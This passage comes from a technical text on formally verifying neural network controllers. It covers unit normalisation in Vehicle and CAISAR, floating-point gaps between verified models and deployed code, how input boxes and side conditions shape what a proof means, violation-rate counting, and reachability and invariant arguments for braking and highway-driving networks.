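The compiler then eliminates the physical quantities. If x₀ and x₁ are the network's inputs, then x = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4. Writing y₀ for the output v gives

v + 2x − p = y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4.

| In physical units | In the solver's query |
|---|---|
| −3.25 ≤ x ≤ 3.25 | 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625 |
| −3.25 ≤ p ≤ 3.25 | 0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625 |
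| Violation: v + 2x − p ≥ 1.25 | y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25 |
| Violation: v + 2x − p ≤ −1.25 | y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75 |

Vehicle generates two queries for Marabou, one for each possible violation. The input bounds need no rounding, because 0.09375 and 0.90625 are 3/32 and 29/32, which binary arithmetic represents exactly. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts the input values back to physical units, so the engineer sees x₀ = 0.9 and x₁ = 0.5 as readings of 3.2 m and 0 m.

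The example first appeared in an earlier paper, also titled *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke et al., 2022). In that version, the network took its readings in metres and the queries contained ±3.25 directly. Adding normalisation changed the numbers in the queries but not the sensor bounds in the specification.

The compiler removes the arithmetic errors described above, and Daggitt and colleagues have proved its translation to solver queries correct. But it cannot check whether 4 and 8 are the constants the car's own software uses. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on a drug-delivery system, reduces this risk by having Vehicle load the normalisation constants from external files instead of having someone type them into the specification. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so a later check fails if someone has retrained the network. Vehicle's documentation explains how to print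 the generated queries, so engineers can compare a few bounds with their own calculations.

The physical quantities may appear only in linear expressions, so a braking requirement that contains c²/(2g), like the one in the previous section, would produce an error message instead of a query.

### Unnormalised ACAS Xu properties in CAISAR

CAISAR instead adds the normalisation to the network as extra operations before the first layer, and the reverse conversion after the last. The solver then receives bounds in feet and radians together with an extended network that accepts them.

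Alberti and colleagues tested this on the ten ACAS Xu properties, using one network per property. They ran each property in two versions, one with normalised bounds and the original network, and the other with physical bounds and the extended network. They used four verifiers and averaged the times over three runs. The table gives the results for four of the properties with PyRAT and nnenum.

| Property | PyRAT, normalised | PyRAT, physical | nnenum, normalised | nnenum, physical |
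|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 8 s | 11 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| φ4 | 25 s | Timeout (246 s) | 4 s | 4 s |
| φ9 | 61 s | Timeout (246 s) | 6 s | 9 s |
| φ10 | 13 s | Timeout (246 s) | 4 s | 5 s |

Alberti and colleagues point to the way CAISAR splits the input into single numbers as the cause of the slowdown, since verifiers work best on large arrays. The added operations are linear and introduce no new ReLUs, so they do not make the mathematical problem harder. nnenum was barely slower, although a known bug in its file reader made it crash on some of the extended networks. Vehicle avoids this overhead by rewriting the bounds and leaving the network unchanged.

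Marabou could not read the extended networks because it does not support one of the added operations. Its Python wrapper, maraboupy, does support it and returned counterexamples to φ4, φ5 and φ9 within about five seconds each. No counterexamples should exist, since these properties hold in their original form and changing units does not alter them. nnenum proved all three with the same physical bounds.

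maraboupy also returned a counterexample to the *normalised* version of φ10, which Marabou itself had proved, so the added operations cannot be the only cause. It had warned of degraded floating-point accuracy on φ10. CAISAR writes its specifications with 64-bit numbers while the ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit ones, and Alberti and colleagues suggest that this may explain the contradiction. They also found that Marabou and its wrapper treat network files inconsistently, and reported this to the developers. Marabou's *Issues* page already listed a discrepancy between its C++ and Python file readers in February 2024.

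An engineer who used only maraboupy might have spent weeks retraining a network to fix faults it did not have. Running the network once on each returned input would have exposed the error.

### Real numbers and the program in the vehicle

Even if the input box is correct, a proof about a network that computes in exact arithmetic may not hold for the program in the vehicle, which uses floating-point numbers and rounds after almost every operation. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified model and the running program the *implementation gap*.

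Rounding can break properties that are obviously true in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input takes it just past 16, where 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart. The sum is rounded up, so the divisor is slightly too large and the result slightly too small.

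The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. The ONNX format does not fix the order of additions, so the same file can give different outputs on different processors. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for the exact function can therefore be unsound for the deployed program.

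A margin in the requirement, as in the braking example, also guards against these errors. Engineers must bound the rounding error that accumulates in the actual program, then prove the requirement with a margin at least that large.

The more direct solution is to verify the program itself with a *software verifier*, which analyses source code, including its rounding. The engineers translate the network into C, let each input be any floating-point number within its bounds, and add an error statement that the program reaches only if the output violates the requirement. The verifier then tests the falsification claim for the program by searching for an input that reaches the error statement.

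Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 such problems with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the tools on average answered 11 per cent of the problems correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly, and were inconclusive on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones.

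CBMC solved 80 of the 331 problems converted from VNN-COMP and the other seven tools solved none, although the networks in those problems have only two or three hidden layers. Newer versions have not steadily improved either. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 problems but got ten others wrong, while its 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114. Engineers therefore cannot yet count on a software-level proof for a network the size of ACAS Xu's.

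### Replaying a counterexample

Engineers can check a solver's counterexample with one run of the deployed code. They convert the input back to physical units, check that it lies in the intended box and feed it to the vehicle's own software at the point where sensor readings normally arrive. If the output violates the requirement, the fault is real, even if the solver made errors. The run also tests the normalisation code.

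Manino and colleagues replayed reported counterexamples when they converted the VNN-COMP problems to C. In 206 of the 208 problems with a reported violation, they reproduced a counterexample in the C program. For the other two, none of the eleven available counterexamples worked, so they dropped both problems. A failed replay gives engineers reason to look for a wrong constant, a faulty file reader or a score so close to the limit that rounding decides the result. It does not prove that the program meets the requirement, because a violation may still exist at a neighbouring input.

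An UNSAT answer provides no input to replay, but engineers can run the corners of the physical box through the deployed normalisation code and compare the results with the solver's bounds. In the braking example with the wrong mean, the vehicle's software would convert a gap of 20 m to −0.25, while the solver's bound was −0.3125.

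## How the width and shape of the box change what a result means

A solver's answer applies only to the set of inputs in the query, but engineers often need to know about a different set. They may have a proof for gaps up to 20 m and want to allow 25 m, or have a counterexample from a wide box and need to know whether it still applies to a narrower one. Two inclusion rules determine which answers carry over.

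### What carries over from one box to another

Let A and B be input boxes, with A inside B.

- **A proof over B is also a proof over A.** Any input in A is also in B, so the proof over B already guarantees that its output meets the requirement.
- **A counterexample in A is also a counterexample in B.** It violates the requirement and, because it lies in A, it lies in B too.

A proof over one box may not hold for a larger box, and a counterexample in the larger box may not refute the claim for the smaller one. For example, the braking model brakes when its score s is positive. For gap g and closing speed c, s = c − g + 12, except at a few very short gaps, where s is positive anyway. Over gaps of 5 to 20 m and closing speeds of 10 to 30 m/s, the lowest score is 2, so the claim that the model brakes holds. If the engineers extend the gap range to 25 m, the larger box includes the point (25,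 10), where s = −3, and the claim fails for that box.

| Known answer | For a smaller box inside | For a larger box around |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | UNSAT | Open |
| SAT | Open, unless the counterexample lies in the smaller box | SAT |

ACAS Xu property φ6 is an example of the first rule, perhaps by accident. Its box includes distances up to 62,000 ft, while the full input range in φ7 ends at 60,760 ft. Reluplex proved φ6 over the whole box, so the result still holds for the part within the input range despite the extra 1,240 ft.

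The proofs of the two rules do not depend on A and B being boxes, so the rules hold for input sets of any shape. Proofs can also be combined, because a requirement that holds throughout each of two sets holds throughout their union.

### A box that is too narrow and too wide at once

In the extended braking box, the model fails to brake wherever g is at least c + 12. These inputs form a triangle with corners at (22, 10), (25, 10) and (25, 13). The triangle has an area of 4.5 and the box has an area of 400, so 1.125 per cent of the box violates the requirement.

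Whether these are faults depends on what the engineers meant by "close and closing in fast". At (25, 10), contact is 2.5 seconds away if both vehicles keep their speeds. The least urgent encounter in the original box, (20, 10), is 2 seconds from contact. If the engineers wanted the model to brake only within 2 seconds of contact, it is right not to brake at (25, 10). Only one eighteenth of the triangle lies within 2 seconds of contact.

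Both boxes leave out a much more dangerous encounter. At (40, 25), contact is 1.6 seconds away, but the score is −3 and the model does not brake. The original proof is still valid, but it does not cover a gap of 40 m.

Widening the box to the full range of the radar from the earlier example, 0.5 to 150 m, adds (40, 25) but also (100, 10), where contact is ten seconds away and braking would be a nuisance. The model now violates the requirement in 79 per cent of the box, but only 7 per cent of the violating area lies within 2 seconds of contact. A solver may return any violation, and a search that minimises the score would end at (150, 10), the least urgent encounter in the box. Retraining the model on such counterexamples would teach it to brake for distant vehicles.

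No single box can solve this problem, whatever its limits, because urgency depends on the ratio of the gap to the closing speed, and a box limits each separately.

### Adding a linear side condition

For a gap g and a positive closing speed c, contact within 2 seconds means g/c ≤ 2, or g ≤ 2c. This *side condition* is linear, so a solver that accepts linear constraints on inputs can include it in the query. Ehlers defines the verification problem in this general form, with linear constraints over inputs and outputs together.

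Suppose the engineers keep closing speeds of 10 to 30 m/s and gaps of 0.5 to 150 m, and add g ≤ 2c. The model fails to brake where g ≥ c + 12, so violations must satisfy

c + 12 ≤ g ≤ 2c.

Violations are possible only if c is at least 12. They form a triangle with corners at (24, 12), (42, 30) and (60, 30), which covers 20.5 per cent of the new input set. Every point in the triangle is an encounter within 2 seconds of contact in which the model does not brake. The triangle contains (40, 25) but not (25, 10) or (100, 10).

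The triangle also shows that the model's braking distance increases too slowly with closing speed. For each extra metre per second, the model starts braking one metre earlier, while a two-second rule requires two metres. The fixed 12 m makes up the difference up to a closing speed of 12 m/s, and above that the model brakes too late.

The original box lies inside the new set, because its gaps never exceed 20 m and 2c is always at least 20. A corrected model that passed the new check would therefore not need a separate check on the original box.

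Side conditions can also describe sensor noise more realistically than a separate interval for each input can. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Ehlers first let each pixel away from the image's edge vary by up to 8 per cent. His solver proved in under two minutes that the network could not read a particular 3 as a 4. At 12 per cent, the solver timed out after four hours. He then replaced the limit on each pixel with a limit of 5 per cent on the difference in noise between neighbouring pixels, since stains on paper have gradual edges. The proof took nine minutes, although individual pixels could now change by much more than 12 per cent.

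### Covering a set with several boxes

Some input sets come in separate pieces and need more than one box. φ6 requires "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder flying in nearly the opposite direction, if its bearing is at least 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) to either side. It uses two boxes, one for each side, because a single bearing interval covering both would also include intruders straight ahead. At the highest speeds and the shortest distance in φ6, an intruder straight ahead would reach the ownship in 5 seconds, so "clear of conflict" would be bad advice.

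Boxes can also approximate a sloping border when a solver does not accept side conditions. For g ≤ 2c, where g is the gap and c is the closing speed, the engineers could split closing speeds into four 5 m/s bands and give each its own maximum gap.

| Closing speed (m/s) | Outer boxes: gap up to | Inner boxes: gap up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 30 m | 20 m |
| 15 to 20 | 40 m | 30 m |
| 20 to 25 | 50 m | 40 m |
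| 25 to 30 | 60 m | 50 m |

By the inclusion rules, the outer boxes are suited to proofs and the inner boxes to finding faults. The four outer boxes contain every encounter with g ≤ 2c, so a proof over all of them covers the whole set. They also contain points outside the set, such as (30, 10), which is 3 seconds from contact, and a violation there is not a real failure. The inner boxes contain only encounters within 2 seconds of contact, so any counterexample in them is real, such as (30, 15), where s = −3. But a proof over the inner boxes would miss some encounters along the set's border. The outer boxes are 13 per cent larger in area than the set. Halving the width of the bands halves this excess but doubles the number of queries.

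### Encounters that cannot happen, and crashes that nobody can prevent

In a box, each input varies independently of the others, so the box can contain combinations that never occur. Suppose a new version of the braking model also receives the car's own speed v, from 0 to 40 m/s. If the vehicle ahead never reverses, the closing speed c cannot exceed v. But the box includes the combination v = 5 m/s and c = 30 m/s, which would require the vehicle ahead to reverse at 25 m/s. Half the area spanned by v and c consists of such combinations.

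A counterexample in which the closing speed c exceeds the car's own speed v is no reason to change the model, and the side condition c ≤ v excludes such cases. But this condition assumes that there is no oncoming car in the same lane. It also applies to true speeds, not readings. If both speed readings can be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the condition on the readings has to be c ≤ v + 1 m/s, or the proof will leave out some real encounters.

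Other encounters are possible, but the car can no longer avoid a crash. If the car can brake at 8 m/s² and the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, it needs a gap of at least c²/16 metres to avoid a crash at a closing speed of c m/s. At 20 m/s, that is 25 m, which is more than any gap in the original box. In 80 per cent of that box, even immediate braking is too late. The proof that the model brakes everywhere in the box therefore mostly covers situations in which braking can't prevent a crash.

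But at (40, 25), the car needs just over 39 m to brake and has 40 m. The model does not brake until the gap falls below 37 m, about an eighth of a second later, which is too late to avoid the crash.

Whether to exclude encounters where a crash is unavoidable depends on the requirement. Requiring the model to brake makes sense even in those encounters, because braking reduces the impact. But if the model's action must prevent a crash, every model will fail until the engineers remove those states from the input region. They could instead use an invariant as the input region, provided that none of its states is a collision.

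The exact condition g ≥ c²/16 is curved, so a linear solver cannot use it directly. It can instead use straight lines that touch the curve from below. The line that touches it at 24 m/s, for example, gives g ≥ 3c − 36. Every encounter that meets the exact condition also meets the linear one, so a proof over this slightly larger set still covers all avoidable crashes. The engineers only have to check any counterexample against the exact condition.

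### Two ACAS Xu counterexamples with different meanings

Even when the input set is well chosen, a counterexample may reveal a fault in the requirement rather than in the network. Two of the properties from *Reluplex* show both outcomes.

φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a slow intruder at least 55,948 ft away. Katz and colleagues checked it on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, and Reluplex found violations in 35. They later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may advise another turn even when the intruder is far away.

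The distance between the aircraft supports this judgement. At the speeds in the box, they would need at least 44 seconds to meet, so an unnecessary turn is more of a nuisance than a danger. But the explanation is incomplete, because a preference for repeating "weak left" would explain why that advisory scores best but doesn't explain why "clear of conflict" scores worse than all four turns, including the strong ones. If the behaviour is acceptable, the requirement was too strict and needs rewriting. Until it is rewritten, every later check will produce the same 35 failures, and engineers may overlook a new one among them.

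φ8 applies to a single network, for a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left". The box describes an intruder behind and to the right, flying in roughly the same direction. The network should either continue with "weak left" or return to "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which it does neither. Katz and colleagues found that the network's output for this input disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

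Both answers were SAT, so the two cases could not be told apart from the solver's output. For φ8, the table provided an independent reference. Without one, engineers must decide case by case whether a counterexample is a fault, as they would for φ2.

### Boxes around single encounters

Engineers can take one encounter with a known correct output, put a small box around it, and require the output to stay the same throughout the box. This property, called *local robustness*, requires only an example and a width, not an expert description of the situation.

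Ehlers used such boxes to check his collision predictor. It has six inputs: the other vehicle's relative position in two directions, its speed and starting direction, and the turning rates of both vehicles. He simulated 3,000 encounters, half of them collisions, and left out near misses, in which the safety margins around the vehicles overlapped but the vehicles did not touch. In 86 of 100 attempts, training produced a network that classified every example correctly.

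For each of the first 100 encounters, Ehlers looked for the largest ε at which the label stays the same when every normalised input changes by up to ε. He searched between 0 and 0.05 by *bisection*, starting at the midpoint, 0.025. If the solver proves the claim there, the search continues in the upper half, and if it finds a counterexample, the search continues in the lower half. The inclusion rules make this valid, because a proof covers every smaller ε and a counterexample rules out every larger one. Five halvings reduce the range to below the target precision of 0.002, so the 100 encounters took 500 queries. Ehlers used the queries to compare solvers and published the running times, but not the values of ε.

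Local boxes cover very little of the input space. Four of the six inputs range from 0 to 1, and the two turning rates range from −1 to 1. Even if the boxes around all 100 encounters had reached ε = 0.05 without overlapping, they would have filled only one part in 40,000 of the space. The correct label may also change inside a box. If a near-collision lies within ε of a real collision, a network that gives both the same label is wrong about one of them.

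Katz and colleagues' experiment on how proof time grows with box width also used local boxes. It covered five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network and five values of the maximum change δ.

| Input | Largest δ proved | Smallest δ with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | None found |
| 3 | 0.1 | None found |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.1 | None found |

If δ is on the network's normalised scale, as its size suggests, a δ of 0.1 corresponds to about 6,000 ft in distance, 36 degrees in each angle and 110 to 120 ft/s in speed. A box this wide contains very different encounters, so a change of advisory inside it is not necessarily a fault. Katz and colleagues therefore expect engineers to set an acceptable δ for each input separately. They also describe a *global* version, which requires that no two inputs within δ of each other produce scores that differ by more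 than a fixed amount. Checking this version takes two copies of the network in one query, and they could prove it only for small networks.

Solver developers have since applied a search like Ehlers's inside the solver. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the sequence of ever smaller subproblems that branch and bound creates as it fixes more ReLUs. The *verdict boundary* is the depth in the search tree at which the solver's bound first becomes good enough for a proof. It is not a border between safe and unsafe inputs, so it does not measure how safe a network is.

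Most solvers compute a bound at every depth until they reach the boundary. Ren and colleagues' method skips ahead by fixing several ReLUs at once, then narrows down where the boundary is. By the inclusion rules, a claim that is true for one subproblem is true for every subproblem below it, but the *computed* bound can still get worse as the solver goes deeper. In their tests with α,β-CROWN, the bound never worsened along 72 to 99 per cent of paths, depending on the network. On 500 image-classification problems, the method reduced average solving time by 17 to 30 per cent. They did not test it on collision-avoidance networks.

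### How much of the box violates the requirement

A SAT answer does not show how much of the box the violations fill. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore measure the *violation rate*, the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs in the box, counted on a fine grid. For continuous inputs, the rate is the share of the box's volume that violates the property, such as the 1.125 per cent in the extended braking box.

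Their exact method uses an ordinary solver to check whether the box contains a violation and whether it contains an input that meets the requirement. If there is no violation, the whole box counts as safe. If no input meets the requirement, the whole box counts as violating. Otherwise, the method splits the box in two and repeats both checks on each half. They prove that exact counting is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. On small test networks, the exact count took more than three hours with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours with five.

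Their faster method, CountingProVe, estimates the rate in three steps:

1. Sample some violating inputs and split the box so that about half of them fall on each side.
2. Choose one side at random, discard the other and repeat until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count.
3. Multiply that count by 2 for every split.

The estimate is right on average. A violating input survives each random choice with probability 1/2, so it survives n splits with probability 1/2ⁿ, and multiplying by 2ⁿ compensates for this. Any single estimate can still be far too high. Marzari and colleagues therefore divide each one by 2^0.02, which puts its average slightly below the true rate. By *Markov's inequality*, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Each estimate is therefore too high with probability at most 2^−0.02, or about 0.986. They run the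 procedure 350 times and keep the smallest result, which is too high only if all 350 are:

(2^−0.02)^350 = 2^−7 ≈ 0.008.

The smallest result is therefore a valid lower bound with more than 99 per cent confidence. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound.

Between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent of inputs violate φ2 on the ACAS Xu network for a previous "weak left" advisory and 60 seconds to the loss of vertical separation, so the solver's counterexample was not an isolated point. The calculation took four hours. Marzari and colleagues suggest using such violation rates to choose the safest of several networks, but their main results for φ2 are not precise enough for that. The intervals for all five networks include every value from 2.35 to 3.43 per cent, so any of the five could have the lowest rate.

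### Why a share of the box is not a probability on the road

Marzari and colleagues also interpret the violation rate as the probability of an unsafe output. This is correct if inputs are uniformly distributed over the box, but gaps and closing speeds in traffic are not.

In the extended braking box, all violations occur at closing speeds of 10 to 13 m/s. Suppose gaps are uniformly distributed. If 90 per cent of encounters have closing speeds spread evenly over 10 to 12 m/s and the rest are spread evenly over 12 to 30 m/s, the probability of a violation is about 9 per cent. If only 1 per cent of encounters have closing speeds below 13 m/s, again spread evenly, the probability is 0.075 per cent. These probabilities differ by a factor of 120, although the model, the box and the violation rate are the same.

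The rate also depends on how the engineers express the inputs. Braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed c, so they might use c² as the input instead of c. A uniform distribution over c² puts more weight on high speeds, which lowers the rate from 1.125 to 0.62 per cent even though the model brakes in the same encounters.

Successive inputs are also not independent. A car that approaches at a steady 10 m/s from 60 m away passes through every gap from 25 down to 22 m without braking. The share of encounters with a violation can therefore be much higher than the share of the box that violates the requirement.

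If engineers know how often different inputs occur, they can replace the uniform distribution with a realistic one. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives a method for computing lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation under a chosen distribution. The method splits the box and bounds the network's output in each piece. The lower bound is the total probability of the pieces in which every input violates the requirement. Adding the probability of the undecided pieces gives the upper bound.

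Applied to the extended braking box with a uniform distribution and exact output bounds, the method gives:

| Size of each piece | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m by 10 m/s | 0% | 25% |
| 5 m by 5 m/s | 0% | 6.25% |
| 2.5 m by 2.5 m/s | 0% | 4.69% |
| 1.25 m by 1.25 m/s | 0.39% | 2.34% |

The true value, 1.125 per cent, lies between the bounds at every stage. These bounds are certain except for rounding errors in the probabilities, which the method does not control, whereas CountingProVe's interval is only likely to contain the true value. Using another distribution changes only the weights of the pieces. To handle a linear side condition, the method computes the probability that an input both violates the requirement and satisfies the condition, then divides it by the probability of satisfying the condition. Boetius and colleagues report an average running time of 21 seconds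 on an earlier ACAS Xu robustness study, compared with 33 minutes for the previous tool.

The engineers still have to estimate the distribution from data, and an error in the estimate directly affects the calculated probability of a violation. A rough upper limit on how likely any part of the box is may be easier to defend. If no part is more than ten times as likely as under a uniform distribution, the probability of a violation is at most ten times the violation rate, or 11.25 per cent in the braking example.

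### Where the violations lie

Engineers can compute a *preimage*, the set of all inputs in the box that lead to a given kind of output. Unlike a rate or probability, it shows which encounters need attention. In the extended braking box, the preimage of "does not brake" is the triangle with corners at (22, 10), (25, 10) and (25, 13).

With more inputs and more ReLUs, an exact preimage can consist of many pieces. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on networks that issue vertical advisories to aircraft. The exact method produced 131 pieces on average and took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which guarantees that every piece lies inside the preimage, covered 91 per cent of it with 15 boxes in 12.8 seconds. The paper's own method, RF-ProVe, achieved about the same coverage with 15 boxes in 0.3 seconds.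 It learns likely boxes from sampled inputs, then tests 1,379 random points in each box that does not already contain that many samples. If more than 0.5 per cent of a box lay outside the preimage, the chance of all 1,379 points passing would be below one in 1,000. On average, 0.06 per cent of the inputs in the returned boxes were outside the preimage.

Whether a partial preimage is safe to use depends on which outputs it describes. Suppose a backup system takes over whenever an input falls in the known *violating* region. If that region covers only 90 per cent of the violations, the backup does not act on the other 10 per cent. It is safer to compute the region where the requirement *holds* and let the backup take over everywhere else. If the computed region leaves out 10 per cent of the inputs that meet the requirement, the backup only acts more often than necessary. But every box in the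 region must be free of violations, which PREMAP guarantees and RF-ProVe does not.

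## From one correct decision to the absence of collisions

A solver can prove that the braking model brakes at every gap from 5 to 20 m and every closing speed from 10 to 30 m/s. This does not prove that the car avoids the vehicle ahead, because each output changes the next input. Suppose the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, and every half second the model's output makes the car either brake at 8 m/s² or keep its own speed. At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the model brakes. Half a second later the gap is 16 m and the closing speed is 6 m/s, which is below the range covered by the proof, so the proof covers only the first decision of this encounter.

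The model brakes again at (16, 6) but releases the brake at (14, 2), where its score is 0. This does no harm, because it brakes again half a second later at a gap of 13 m. But the proof over the box does not guarantee that every run avoids a collision.

A sequence of advisories can also fail even when each one is reasonable by itself. Julian and Kochenderfer allowed HorizontalCAS's position readings to be wrong by up to 5 per cent of the distance to the intruder. In many situations, the network could then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, regardless of its previous advisory. Either turn might avoid the intruder, but an aircraft that keeps switching between them may not. They could not prove safety in this case, and they describe the single-decision properties from *Reluplex* as sanity checks that do not guarantee safety over time.

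### Reachability: moving a set of states forward

*Reachability analysis* starts from a set of possible states. Each step computes which outputs the learned model can give for states in the set, then uses a motion model to calculate where the vehicles could be at the next decision. The result becomes the starting set for the next step. If no set contains a collision, none can happen within the steps covered.

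Suppose the braking car starts 40 to 42 m behind the other vehicle, with a closing speed of 15 to 16 m/s. The table below shows how these ranges change over time. From 1.5 s onwards, it covers the cars that braked at 1.0 s.

| Time (s) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 to 16 | 40 to 42 | Keep speed |
| 0.5 | 15 to 16 | 32 to 34.5 | Keep speed |
| 1.0 | 15 to 16 | 24 to 27 | Brake or keep speed |
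| 1.5 | 11 to 12 | 17 to 20.5 | Brake |
| 2.0 | 7 to 8 | 12 to 16 | Brake |
| 2.5 | 3 to 4 | 9 to 13.5 | Brake |
| 3.0 | −1 to 0 | 8 to 13 | Keep speed |

These cars stop closing on the vehicle ahead while the gap is still at least 8 m. After that, the gap cannot shrink as long as that vehicle keeps its speed.

The analysis must also follow the cars that did not brake at 1.0 s. If it treats every state in that row as one where the model might keep its speed, it includes a car at (24, 16) that waits another half second. That car would have 16 m left at 16 m/s, which is exactly its braking distance, so it would stop with no gap left. This collision is spurious because the score at (24, 16) is 4, so the model brakes there. The only state in the row where the model keeps its speed is (27, 15), and a car that waits there still stops with about 5 m to spare. Dividing the row into smaller boxes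 would remove the false alarm.

Like the triangle relaxation of a ReLU, the method can therefore prove safety but not danger. Its errors also build up, because each step starts from a set that the previous step enlarged. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, note that tools of this kind usually cover only a limited time span and slow down sharply as that span grows.

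Forward sets work especially badly when a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, because a single convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them. Dong and colleagues therefore work backwards from the states that count as collisions, computing all the states from which two vehicles' networks could cause a collision in one step. If every one of those states is already a collision, vehicles that have not yet collided will never collide. For one pair of simulated agents, this calculation took 11 seconds.

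### Invariants: one step that covers all later ones

An invariant gives a guarantee without a time limit. The engineers look for a set of states I and prove that

- every encounter starts in I,
- no state in I is a collision, and
- from every state in I, the model's action keeps the vehicles in I until the next decision.

The state is then in I after the first decision, so it is in I after the second, and so on for as long as the vehicles move. Like the verification claims in earlier sections, the third condition is a claim about every state in a set, but the set is now I rather than the hand-picked box.

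For the braking model, a natural candidate is the set of states in which the car can still stop closing in time. For positive c, this means g > c²/16, where c²/16 is the braking distance from the previous section. Braking preserves this condition, because the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount. Keeping speed for half a second shortens the gap by c/2 and leaves the braking distance unchanged, so that action is safe only if

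g − c/2 > c²/16.

The model keeps its speed only when g is at least c + 12. In the worst case, g = c + 12, the inequality becomes c/2 + 12 > c²/16, which holds for closing speeds up to about 18.4 m/s. Therefore, the states with g > c²/16 and closing speeds up to 18 m/s, together with the states in which the gap is positive and not shrinking, form an invariant set. This set contains the whole starting set of the reachability example, and the proof needs only one step.

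The claim fails at higher closing speeds. At (40, 25), for example, the model brakes too late to prevent an avoidable crash. If the model decided every 0.1 s instead, the closing-speed limit would rise from 18.4 to about 22.8 m/s, so the invariant depends on the reaction time as well as the network.

A smaller set inside an invariant may not itself be invariant, because a car that stays in the larger set can still leave the smaller one. By contrast, a proof that the model brakes throughout a box also holds in any smaller box. If the invariant is restricted to gaps of at least 5 m, a car at (7, 10) starts inside the restricted set and brakes correctly, but leaves the set because it doesn't stop closing until the gap is 0.75 m.

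Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, use invariants to check cruise-control and lane-keeping software. They first compute a *control invariant set* within the operational design domain. From each state in this set, some permitted action keeps the vehicle in the set. The controller may not choose such an action, so they check the controller separately. This check covers only one step, whereas the computation needed to check whole sequences generally grows exponentially with their length. Finding the set can also require a lot of computation, but engineers do this separately from the code check.

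Engineers can divide such an argument between two tools, as in the crosswind example. Daggitt and colleagues write the division as

**ψ(N) and, for all f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))**

N is the network, ψ is the requirement on its outputs, S is the surrounding software, W is the physical world and Φ is the safety of the whole system. A neural network solver proves ψ(N), and a theorem prover proves the rest without needing the network's weights.

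### The highway study: a braking-distance condition

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied this division to a network that drives a car along a straight highway lane by choosing to brake, keep speed or accelerate. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and NCubeV is a network verifier that accepts polynomial constraints.

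Unlike the vehicle in the braking example, the car ahead may brake at full force at any moment. Let g be the gap between the cars, v the controlled car's speed and w the speed of the car ahead. Let b be the deceleration that the controlled car can always achieve and B the hardest braking of the car ahead. If both cars brake to a standstill, a gap remains when

**v²/(2b) < g + w²/(2B).**

This condition, together with limits on both speeds and the fact that the cars are not already touching, forms the invariant.

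The safe actions depend on how much room the car has beyond this minimum. Braking is always safe inside the invariant. Keeping speed is safe only if the car could do so for the whole reaction time T and then still stop, and accelerating must leave room for both the extra distance and the higher speed. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, b is 4 m/s², B is 5 m/s², T is 1 s and the car accelerates at 5 m/s². The gap must then exceed these values:

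| Action for the next second | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|
| Brake | 22.5 m |
| Keep speed | 52.5 m |
| Accelerate | 95.6 m |

Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a car whose controller respects these limits never hits the car ahead, however long the trip lasts. The proof allows the reaction time to vary up to T and the braking force to vary above its minimum. They proved a matching result for a controlled car with another car behind it, but checked the networks only for the case with a car ahead.

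The claim about the network is then "invariant implies safe action", which means that for every input satisfying the stopping condition, the network must brake, or else keep its speed or accelerate with enough room for that choice. This claim contains squared speeds, so a solver for purely linear constraints cannot handle it directly. The original formula also included accelerations and clock readings that the network never receives. Prebet and colleagues removed them and used KeYmaera X to prove that the shorter formula is equivalent under their assumptions about the surrounding software.

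The network can also receive data on up to three further cars ahead. For these, they assumed that each car is slower than the next one in front of it, so that the car directly ahead would not hit anything. This leaves out a common and dangerous situation where the car ahead is catching up with a slower queue. A collision there could stop it more abruptly than its brakes could, and the condition with w²/(2B) would no longer hold.

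### What the highway crash counts measure

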